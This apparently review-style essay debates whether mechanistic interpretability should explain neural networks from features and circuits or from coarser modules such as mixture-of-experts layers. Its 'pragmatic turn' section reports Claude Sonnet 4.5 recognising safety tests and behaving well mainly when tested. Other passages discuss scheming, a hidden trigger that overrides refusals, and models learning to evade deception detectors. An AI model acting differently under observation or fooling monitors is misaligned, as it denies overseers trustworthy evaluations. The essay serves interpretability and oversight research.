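# Mechanistic interpretability as a scientific paradigm for neural networks: explaining them from their smallest parts or from their modules

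## Background: the parts of a network, the scales of description and what a paradigm is

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, trace its beginnings to work on image-recognition networks and define its aim as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. But nobody wrote source code for a neural network. Engineers choose a design and training data, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good, without explaining what those numbers compute.

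Researchers disagree about the scale at which to explain a neural network. A microscopic theory would describe a network in terms of its smallest meaningful parts and how they interact. A coarse description treats large groups of parts as single units and leaves out what happens inside them, much as an engineer can work with the pressure of a gas and ignore its molecules. Both camps want predictive understanding, the ability to predict what a network will do in cases that weren't used to form the explanation.

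### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and begins by replacing each token with a vector, or list of numbers. A vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. A final step turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities of the next token.

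A network's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input once training ends. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, so they change from one input to the next. Researchers can look for structure in the weights to study what the network can do in general, and examine the activations to see what it is doing with a particular input.

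The vector at each position runs through the whole stack, and researchers call it the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the update from layer $l$ to the next as

$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$$

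The final vector is a sum of contributions from the network's parts, so a researcher can separate them and ask how much each one raised or lowered the score of a given token.

An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, each copying information from the streams of some tokens into the stream of another. A head's weights determine separately which tokens it copies from and what it copies. Feed-forward layers consist of neurons and work on each position alone. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple non-linear function to get its activation. The simplest such function, the ReLU, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron then adds a fixed vector to the stream, in proportion to its activation.

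A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, Elhage and colleagues note, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the dimensions they communicate through by about a hundred to one. This is one reason to doubt that a researcher could interpret the stream one number at a time. Another is that rotating the stream's coordinates and adjusting the weights to match would produce a network that behaves identically, so no individual coordinate is special. Neurons were the natural first candidates for the smallest meaningful part because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately, which gives them some significance as individual units.

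### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as the text being in French or an image containing a curve. Most researchers treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations. The classic evidence comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", which suggests that one direction represents gender and another represents royalty.

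A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example in language models involves induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues found and named in small models made only of attention layers. Suppose "Barack Obama" appears early in a text and "Barack" appears again later. An attention head in an early layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so "Obama" is marked with "Barack". When the model reaches the second "Barack", an induction head in a later layer attends to the token with the matching mark, "Obama", and raises its score as the next word. The computation needs both heads, in separate layers, so it appears only in models with at least two attention layers.

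Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, while a neuron that responds to only one is called monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons make circuits harder to trace than they would be if each neuron stood for one feature. The leading explanation for them is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in very small networks, and the smallest case can be worked out in a few lines of arithmetic.

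Take two neurons and three features: "French", "code" and "dates". Space the three directions evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

- French: (1, 0)
- code: (−0.5, 0.87)
- dates: (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, their vectors add. Reading a feature back means multiplying the two activations by the two numbers of that feature's direction, summing the products and applying a ReLU. If only French is present, the activations are (1, 0). The read-out gives 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others, and the ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the two neurons represent all three features correctly. The read-out becomes inaccurate when features occur together.

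| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Read-out: French | Read-out: code | Read-out: dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| code | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| French and code | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When French and code are both present, each is recovered at half strength. When all three features are present, their vectors cancel and none is recovered. This loss is called interference, and it results from representing three features with two neurons. Both neurons are also polysemantic. Neuron 1 shifts for all three features, and neuron 2 rises for code and falls for dates, so no single concept describes either neuron, even though each of the three directions represents a single feature.

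Whether superposition is worth the interference it causes depends on how often features occur together. If three features are each present in 5% of inputs, independently of one another, two or more occur together in about 0.7% of inputs, compared with half of inputs if each is present half the time. Trained toy networks with two dimensions for five features kept only the two most important when all five were usually present. When the five were equally important and each appeared 5% of the time, the network stored all of them, as the corners of a regular pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never used superposition, because they could not filter out the interference. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, where features differ in importance and tend to occur together.

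A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network used to undo superposition. It rewrites a vector of activations as a combination of directions from a large dictionary, which has far more entries than the vector has numbers. It is trained to reproduce the original vector accurately while using few entries at once. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would represent the two activations with three dictionary entries, one per feature, of which usually one is active. Researchers then inspect the inputs that activate each entry and try to name it. Each layer they study needs a separate training run, and Herbst and colleagues cite the amount of computing this takes as a reason to look for units that don't require such training.

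### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many current models already contain one candidate for a larger unit. In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters (mostly weights). A mixture-of-experts model replaces some or all of the feed-forward layers with collections of smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Despite the name, nobody assigns an expert a subject, and researchers disagree about what experts come to specialise in.

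Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, set out the standard layer. For a token whose current vector is $x$, a small component called the router computes one score per expert. A function called the softmax converts the scores into positive numbers $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ that sum to one. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the largest values, runs only those, and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its $p_i$. Some designs also include shared experts, which process every token whatever the router does. Writing $K$ for the set of chosen experts, $E_i$ for the routed experts and $E^{(s)}_j$ for the $n_s$ shared ones, the output is

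$$y = \sum_{i \in K} p_i \, E_i(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{n_s} E^{(s)}_j(x)$$

Suppose there are four routed experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax converts these scores to weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With $k = 2$, the layer adds 0.64 times the output of expert 1 to 0.24 times the output of expert 2, and it does not run experts 3 and 4 for this token.

Left alone, a router tends to settle on a few favourites. An expert that receives more tokens early in training improves faster, which leads the router to send it still more. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing loss, a penalty for uneven use:

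$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LB}} = n_r \sum_{i=1}^{n_r} \bar{f}_i \, \bar{P}_i$$

Here $n_r$ is the number of routed experts, $\bar{f}_i$ the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $\bar{P}_i$ the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and two per token, even use gives 4 × 4 × (0.5 × 0.25) = 2. If every token goes to the same two experts with probability one half each, the result is 4 × 2 × (1 × 0.5) = 4. Training adds a small multiple of this quantity to the main objective of predicting the next token. This penalty exists for efficiency, but it also affects how experts specialize. Wang and colleagues point out that when developers compute it over only a few documents at a time, it pushes the tokens of a single document to spread across many experts, which makes it harder for any expert to specialize in one subject.

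Routing sparsity is the share of experts active for each token, and a smaller share means sparser routing. This share has fallen sharply in recent models. Mixtral-8x7B, an early open model, uses a quarter of its experts per token, while Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, uses 16 of 896, or under 2%. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts the number active for each token at 104 billion.

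Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone may download its weights, and several other current open-weight models share its design. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026), and its architecture is a mixture of experts (Financial Express, *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*). *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of smaller Google models, some dense and some with experts.

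The details vary in ways that matter for interpreting experts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that balance the load across experts mostly without a penalty term. In their first few layers, a fixed formula assigns experts by the token's identity alone, so we can work out in advance which experts will process a given token. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that most large models now combine many small experts with a top-$k$ router, but it lists several variants as unsettled, including experts of unequal size and experts shared across all layers.

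For many closed models, outsiders cannot check whether there are experts. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose. Six, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, earned no points for basic information about their models, a category that covers size and architecture. Research on experts is therefore mostly done on open-weight models, and its results may not hold for closed ones.

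For explanation, a module is a part whose internal interactions are much stronger than its interactions with the rest of the network, so researchers can describe it separately. An expert has a clear boundary in the diagram but may not be a module in this sense. Experts write into the same residual stream as everything else, and several of them act on each token together, so experiments have to determine whether they are modules.

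### Scaling laws

A description can be coarser still and leave out the parts altogether. A scaling law is a formula, which researchers fit to a series of training runs, that relates a network's average error to the resources that went into it: the number of parameters, the amount of data or the amount of computation. A common form is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}$$

where $L$ is the error in predicting the next token, $C$ is the computation spent on training, and $L_\infty$, $a$ and $b$ are constants that the fit supplies. If $b$ were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation would remove about 11% of the error above the floor $L_\infty$. Developers fit such curves on small models and use them to forecast the error of a large one before paying to train it.

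A scaling law predicts a larger model's average performance without referring to neurons, features or experts. It does not predict which questions the model will get wrong or whether it will behave badly in some rare situation, which people often hope to learn from interpretability.

### What a paradigm gives a field

Some advocates of a microscopic theory want the study of neural networks to become a mature science, not just a set of useful tools. They often describe this goal in the terms of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm is Kuhn's term for the set of concepts, methods and standards that a scientific field shares. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey summarises the cycle that Kuhn thought fields go through.

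Before a field has a paradigm, its researchers don't agree on a theory or body of facts. Eventually they gather around one approach and begin normal science, using shared concepts and methods to solve puzzles and make progress. They also find anomalies, which are results that the paradigm cannot accommodate. Small changes to the paradigm resolve some anomalies, but others accumulate. When there are enough of them, the field enters a crisis, in which researchers debate assumptions they used to take for granted and try out rival theories. If one rival handles the anomalies better, consensus gradually moves to it in a paradigm shift, and normal science resumes under the new paradigm.

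One of Kuhn's examples comes from chemistry. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. The theory guided much useful work, but it had difficulty explaining why metals gain weight when they burn. Its defenders modified it in several incompatible ways. Antoine Lavoisier's theory that burning bodies take up oxygen eventually replaced it, and changed what chemists weighed and what they counted as an element.

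A shared framework mostly helps researchers build on each other's results. Researchers who agree on what the objects are can compare measurements of them. Agreed standards let them tell a solved problem from an unsolved one without arguing about first principles each time. A paradigm can be wrong, as phlogiston theory was, but it makes errors easier to find because researchers who expect the same result will notice when it doesn't occur. Researchers disagree about whether mechanistic interpretability already has a paradigm.

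The choice of scale determines what objects the field would study. If they are features and circuits, researchers need a reliable way to find them and a way to predict behaviour from millions of small findings. Experts and other large modules are far fewer, but a description at that level could leave out the details on which a rare failure depends. Laws of the whole network already predict averages, but it is unclear how far they extend to particular actions. At what scale should researchers explain neural networks if the aim is to predict what the networks will do?

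## The case for a theory of the smallest parts

The argument for starting with a network's smallest parts draws on the history of biology. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, noted that several sciences began when a new instrument let people see smaller things, as microscopes did with cells and X-ray crystallography did with DNA. These instruments also changed what scientists studied. Cell biology, for example, has its own objects and questions and is not just a more detailed zoology. Olah and colleagues wondered whether neural networks were near a similar, if more modest, turning point, and what researchers would find if they spent thousands of hours tracing individual neurons and their connections.

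They took the form of their theory from Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them: that the cell is the basic unit of living things, and that each cell is both a distinct entity and a building block of the organism. His third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim worth stating even at the risk of that kind of error, and made three of their own:

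- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions in the activations.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study rigorously and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks, a property they called universality.

Their evidence came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some of its neurons, called curve detectors, respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds to one orientation, and together they cover every orientation. Olah and colleagues checked this interpretation in seven ways. When they generated images to make one of these neurons respond strongly, they got curves. As they rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation started. They could also read the algorithm from the weights.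 A curve detector receives strong positive input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, at points that lie along the arc, and negative input from detectors for the opposite orientation. Finally, they set all the weights by hand, following their account of the algorithm, and the hand-built detectors behaved much like the trained ones. They could not rule out that some other, rare kind of image also triggers these neurons, and they did not understand the role of many small weights.

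Other neurons had several meanings, such as one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two neurons with five meanings each are connected, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which researchers cannot consider one at a time. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers would find a way to separate the meanings. Sparse autoencoders are the main attempt so far, and their results are mixed.

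The evidence for universality was even weaker, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four vision networks. In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compared this to the similar anatomies of different animals, and said he found it most remarkable that the networks form the same circuits as well as the same features. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features, but if it were mostly false, they would have to study a few important models and hope that developers stopped replacing them every year.

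*Zoom In* also proposed a standard for judging such work. In 2020, interpretability had no agreed objects, methods or standards, and Olah and colleagues compared it to the fields that Kuhn described as lacking a paradigm. Some researchers wanted to measure how useful interpretability methods are, either with a benchmark or by studying whether explanations help users. Olah and colleagues preferred to study a network as a biologist studies an organism, and to make claims about it that an experiment could refute. Circuits suit this approach because they are small enough that someone who understands one should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. But each such claim covers very little of what the network does.

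### From the weights to untested behaviour

Two years later, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah explained why studying small parts should lead to an understanding of the whole. Taken together with *Zoom In*, the essay supports an argument with five premises:

1. A network's weights are a finite description of everything it computes, and researchers can observe all of them.
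2. There are far too many possible inputs for anyone to learn the network's behaviour by testing it.
3. The network divides into features and circuits that a person can understand separately.
4. Facts about these parts add up to facts about the behaviour of the whole network.
5. The same parts recur in different networks.

If all five are true, someone who knows the parts and how they combine can predict what the network will do on new inputs. They can also reuse much of that knowledge on the next network.

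The first two premises are the easiest to defend. A prompt of only ten tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take $10^{50}$ different forms, while even Kimi K3 has only about $3 \times 10^{12}$ parameters. Olah was once persuaded that only realistic inputs matter, but came to think that these also vary in too many ways, since almost any object could enter a photograph from any side. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, adds that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. They should therefore be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand.

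The third premise is where the comparison with a compiled program does most of its work. A programmer who has only the compiled version of a program can't try every input either. They read the code, which describes the program's behaviour on all inputs in a manageable space. Olah matches the two kinds of work piece by piece:

| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Program binary | Weights |
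| Processor that runs it | Architecture |
| Contents of memory | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature direction |

A programmer reading a compiled program can't understand an instruction such as `y = x + 5` without knowing what `x` and `y` stand for. The compiled program has no variable names, and its memory is a long row of numbers, so the programmer must first work out which stretches of memory belong together and what each one represents. Activations present the same problem. A weight describes how one activation affects another, so we can interpret it only if we know what both activations mean. Olah therefore thinks dividing activations into meaningful features is the field's central task, and that its success depends on it.

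This is also Olah's answer to people who would rather start with modules. He agrees that modules make a program easier to understand, but says a programmer could still get through a program written as one giant function. A program whose memory did not divide into meaningful variables would be far harder to understand. Once researchers have the features, each weight connects two things they understand, which Olah calls the ultimate kind of modularity.

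Nobody wrote source code for a neural network, so there may be no readable version to recover. Olah gives a reason for optimism. Processors work on whole bytes, which encourages programmers to keep related information together, and the non-linear function in each neuron similarly makes a network's features more likely to line up with its neurons. But polysemantic neurons are common, so this pressure is often not enough.

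The fourth premise has the least support. *Zoom In* presents it as something that seems achievable with enough effort. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* concedes that the path to complex behaviour is much longer from low-level details than from a coarser starting point. But the most detailed level requires fewer assumptions, so researchers can be more confident in what they find there.

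### Debuggers and brain scans

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks, which people in the field now call ambitious interpretability, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares this kind of understanding to using a debugger. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values as the program runs, but each run gives only a small and possibly misleading clue. A debugger lets them stop the program and inspect everything, and they often find at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would help most where researchers can't use outward behaviour to decide between two hypotheses, for example when they want to know whether a model is scheming (pretending to share its developers' goals while pursuing others).

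Gao also expects this kind of knowledge to stay useful longer. Future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, and a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. He likens such methods to fixing software by changing settings at random until the problem goes away. Developers who know why a method works have a better idea of which changes would break it.

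Critics often describe complete understanding as too vague a goal to guide research. Gao replies that researchers can measure progress towards it, and describes two kinds of test:

- To test an explanation of a feature, researchers use the explanation alone to predict when the feature will be active. They then put the predicted activations into the model in place of the real ones. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.
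- To test a circuit, they replace the activity of everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. Causal scrubbing is a stricter version, in which they swap in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest metrics, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao sees this as plenty of room for improvement, although it also means that nobody has a complete explanation of a model's behaviour by the strictest standards. As evidence of progress, he compares his team's recent work with a well-known 2022 circuit for one simple language task. That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in all, and left the feed-forward layers unexplained. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels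 and neurons, though only in models it trained from scratch to have few connections. He hopes to produce a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, and to learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a "brain scan" for models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he says it should have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users bypass safeguards. Developers would scan a model, treat it with further training and scan it again, as a doctor might use an MRI before and after prescribing a drug. Behavioural tests are a poor substitute when the problem is deception, and Amodei compares them to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

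Amodei would bet strongly on such a scan within five to ten years, and Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He also reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believes that even a small model may have a billion or more, so most may still be undiscovered. His comparison with MRI doesn't quite fit the microscopic programme. An MRI can reveal a tumour without showing individual cells, so the scan Amodei wants might not need a complete theory of the smallest parts. It would need to detect the signs that distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, and researchers don't yet know at what scale those signs appear.

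### Hidden structure

A commenter on Gao's post considered three possible meanings of "full understanding". The first is that some person could answer any question about the model. The commenter thinks this is unattainable because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no human mind can contain it all.

To answer one question at a time by examining only the relevant parts of a model, a researcher has to know which parts are relevant. Suppose they have correctly traced the circuit that makes a model refuse to help with a weapon. If another circuit, elsewhere among the billions of weights, overrides the refusal whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase, their prediction will be wrong for those prompts. To rule this out, they must show that no other structure in the model invalidates the answer, which requires accounting for the whole model.

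The third answer is to settle for good evidence without proof. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but now thinks two findings make it hard in practice. The first is self-repair. When researchers disable a part of a network, later parts often compensate, so the experiment understates what the disabled part was doing. The second is negative heads, which are attention heads that push against the answer the rest of the circuit promotes. The commenter also wondered why a project that has given up on certainty should be called "ambitious".

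This objection challenges premise 4, that facts about the parts add up to facts about the whole. It can be raised even if every feature has a clear meaning and every circuit works as described. The curve detectors are a small example of the problem, because *Zoom In* gave seven arguments for its account of them and still could not rule out a rare second trigger.

Olah's comparison to compiled programs is a partial reply. No one knows every detail of an operating system, but people understand operating systems well enough to repair and extend them. But they also keep finding security flaws in systems that experts have studied for years. Reverse engineering helps people find hidden faults, but it rarely shows that none are left. If neural networks are similar, microscopic knowledge could greatly improve predictions without guaranteeing that a model will never deceive its users. Gao doesn't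 promise a guarantee. He accepts that full understanding may be impossible, and argues that the benefits would be large enough to justify trying. The commenter doesn't want the work to stop either, and thinks that many of its directions are more likely than others to carry over to very different systems.

### The pragmatic turn

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, led by Neel Nanda, once had the same goal as Gao. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team announced that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering, at least as its own main project. It now chooses problems that seem important for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are concrete tasks on today's models that resemble the problems the team expects later. Critics of the microscopic approach, including Dan Hendrycks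 of the Center for AI Safety, had long doubted it, but this judgement came from people who had spent years trying to make it work.

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explains the change with a case from Anthropic. Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a rate of 0%, unexpectedly lower than before. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. Interpretability researchers recorded the model's activations on two prompts, one telling it that it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gave a direction that roughly represents being in a test. When the researchers removed this direction during the safety tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did this without finding any circuits and with very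 little understanding of how the model recognises tests. Methods based on sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent far more effort, did no better.

The case shows that a little knowledge of a model's internals can be useful, but it also illustrates Gao's worry about methods that work for unknown reasons. The direction might carry some misaligned concepts, in which case removing it could have caused some of the bad behaviour that the removal seemed to uncover. Nanda's team raises this possibility but doesn't think it explains the result. It would take more than the 8% figure to settle the matter, because both explanations predict the same rise.

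The team also lists technical obstacles that bear on different premises. Features can be in superposition across several layers, and sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. The team's overall impression is that networks have some clear structure, which drives the main qualitative features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have made good progress on the clear structure but little on the rest. If this is right, premise 3 is only partly true, because part of the network does not divide into pieces that people can understand.

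Self-repair is also on the list, and counts against premise 4 as before. So does the growing use of models as agents, which take many steps and use outside tools. The weights determine the probabilities of the next token, but what an agent does over a hundred steps also depends on which tokens are sampled and what its tools return. Even a perfect account of a single step would therefore leave much of that behavior unpredicted. On premise 5, the team remarks that much of what interpretability researchers learn doesn't transfer well to new kinds of system, and recommends topics such as superposition that have stayed relevant across several architectures.

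Someone could accept all of Olah's premises and still agree with the team's main argument, which is that we can make AGI go well without near-complete reverse-engineering, and that most researchers would do more good by working on practical tasks. The team also wants results within about ten years, and gives special weight to the possibility that AGI will arrive in two to five. Potts, who defends interpretability warmly, admits that he has no success story in safety. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, OpenAI detected the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find the cause.

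Defenders of the ambitious approach answer that practical methods may work only up to a point. A second commenter on Gao's post argues that most practical methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until a detector for deceptive thoughts stops flagging it, the model may no longer deceive, or it may deceive in ways the detector misses. With a deeper account of the model, the developer could see what had gone wrong and correct it at the source. The commenter thinks such an account could still arrive in time if the technology takes more than a few years to become dangerous and AI systems can do much of the research. This is a good reason to keep some people on the ambitious approach, but it doesn't show that the approach will succeed.

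*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) objects to judging research by its expected uses at all. Venetian glassmakers around 1600 did practical work, making reading spectacles for people with poor sight. Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope and impressed the Venetian senate by showing it distant ships. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was nothing of military value to see, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI gives us a similar chance to learn what thinking is, because for the first time we have a second example of intelligence that we can take apart.

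A reader replied that Galileo already hoped to shed light on the dispute over whether the Earth moves and was not idly curious. Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected story is close to the advice of Nanda's team, which also values curiosity but wants researchers to start where they are likely to find something and to check after about two weeks whether they have. The team adds that persevering with a great idea is easier than knowing which ideas are great. Bau's example supports basic research at any scale, so it gives no particular reason to begin with the smallest parts.

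### Complete understanding of very small models

The two camps also disagree about how to measure success. Nanda's team would judge even ambitious work by how much it helps with practical tasks, while Gao wants explanations that are faithful to what the model computes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for mechanistic explanations of neural networks to detect and correct misalignment, has proposed a goal closer to Gao's. Its executive director calls the programme "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

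The usual way to estimate a model's average error is to run it on a sample of inputs and take the mean. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) describes the goal of understanding a model well enough to work out this average from its weights, without running any samples, at least as accurately for the same amount of computation. Researchers can use this goal to check the argument from premises 1 to 4, by seeing whether knowledge of the mechanism can replace testing.

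ARC's *AlgZoo* contains extremely small networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Hilton reports that they can be remarkably hard to interpret fully. All the weights of the largest one would fit on a few printed pages, so having a short, complete description of a network is evidently not enough to understand it. The difficulty must lie in dividing the network into parts that people can understand, or in working out what those parts do together.

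## The case for reasoning about modules at a coarser scale

If researchers can fail to fully explain a network with 1,408 parameters, explaining a model with trillions of parameters weight by weight looks like a poor plan. The alternative is to find large parts that interact only weakly and describe what each one does, ignoring what happens inside it. Researchers in other fields do this routinely. An astronomer can treat a star as a single object, and a historian can describe the relations between two countries without following every citizen. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) asked what justifies treating such complicated things as if they were simple.

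### Weak links between strong parts

Simon's answer was a property he called near-decomposability. A system has it when the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Inside are rooms with well-insulated walls, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If $T_i$ is the temperature of cubicle $i$, we can write the flow of heat as

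$$\frac{dT_i}{dt} = \sum_j r_{ij}\,(T_j - T_i)$$

where $r_{ij}$ measures how easily heat passes between cubicles $i$ and $j$. It is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall.

Suppose a building has two rooms, each divided into two equal cubicles. The cubicles in the first room start at 30 and 10 degrees, and those in the second at 20 and 0. After a few hours, the first room is at about 20 degrees throughout and the second at about 10. After a few days, the whole building is at 15. The rooms barely affect each other during the first stage, and during the slower second stage each affects the other only through its average temperature. If the first room had started at 25 and 15 degrees, the second stage would have been nearly the same, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe it.

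So a researcher can study one part's behavior over a short period while ignoring the other parts, and over a longer period needs only a summary of them.

Simon acknowledged that very few of the systems one could imagine are nearly decomposable, though how few depends on how large a link we are willing to neglect. But he thought such systems were common in nature, and he explained why with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them with phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart completely. Hora builds stable assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger assembly, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones, so when he is interrupted he loses only the assembly he was working on.

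If each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part, Tempus finishes only about 44 of every million watches he starts, while Hora finishes nine in ten of his assemblies. Simon roughly estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact count gives about 2.3 million additions per watch for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio nearer 2,000, which is still enough to put Tempus out of business. Simon concluded that complex things tend to consist of stable parts because those without stable parts rarely have time to form.

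It is doubtful that this carries over to neural networks.

Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, and no half-finished part has to survive on its own. The parable therefore gives little reason to expect modules in a trained network. Anyone who wants to reason about modules has to find evidence of them or build them into the network.

### What the modules save

If a network's units form modules, a researcher has far fewer relations to examine. Among 1,000 interacting units there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and any of them might matter. Suppose the units instead form ten separate modules of 100. Each module contains 4,950 pairs, so there are 49,500 pairs inside the modules, plus 45 pairs of modules. The total is 49,545, about a tenth as many.

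Dividing a system into modules saves more work as the system grows. A system of 2,000 units has 1,999,000 pairs of units. Dividing it into modules of 100 leaves 99,000 pairs within modules and 190 pairs of modules. Doubling the number of units roughly doubles the work if the modules stay the same size, but quadruples it if every unit interacts with every other.

Modules also make it easier to search for the right explanation. Simon described a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief who can test only complete combinations needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts. Similarly, a researcher with 100 candidate explanations for each of ten modules can easily find the right ones if they can check each explanation separately, but has no realistic chance if they can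 test only complete sets of ten.

All of this depends on the links between modules being weak. In the first example, 450,000 of the 499,500 pairs are of units in different modules. If the links between those units are strong, the researcher has to examine them too, and the 45 summary relations no longer describe how the modules affect each other. Tests of a single module also become unreliable, because its behaviour changes with the state of the others. Simon thought that we might be largely unable to understand complex systems that are not nearly decomposable, because analysing them would take more memory and calculation than we have.

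*Subsets and quotients in interpretability* compares the two ways of simplifying a network to a chapter and a summary of a book. A circuit is like a chapter, which gives the full text of one part of the book and nothing about the rest. It usually predicts behaviour closely on a narrow set of inputs. A description of the modules is like a summary, which covers every chapter without the exact wording, and it should predict some properties of the output on many inputs, but not the exact output.

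The post argues that researchers should combine coarse and fine-grained explanations, using the coarse ones to make the study of small parts manageable. If they first divide a network into modules, different teams can study the circuits of different modules at the same time. They can also choose which modules to study first, since a module for reasoning about human psychology probably deserves more attention than one for simple perception.

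### Experts as ready-made modules

Mixture-of-experts models are attractive for module-level analysis because engineers have already defined the boundaries between modules. Each expert has its own weights and doesn't take input from other experts in the same layer. Researchers can also record which experts the router selected for every token and layer, and how much weight each received, without training an extra network.

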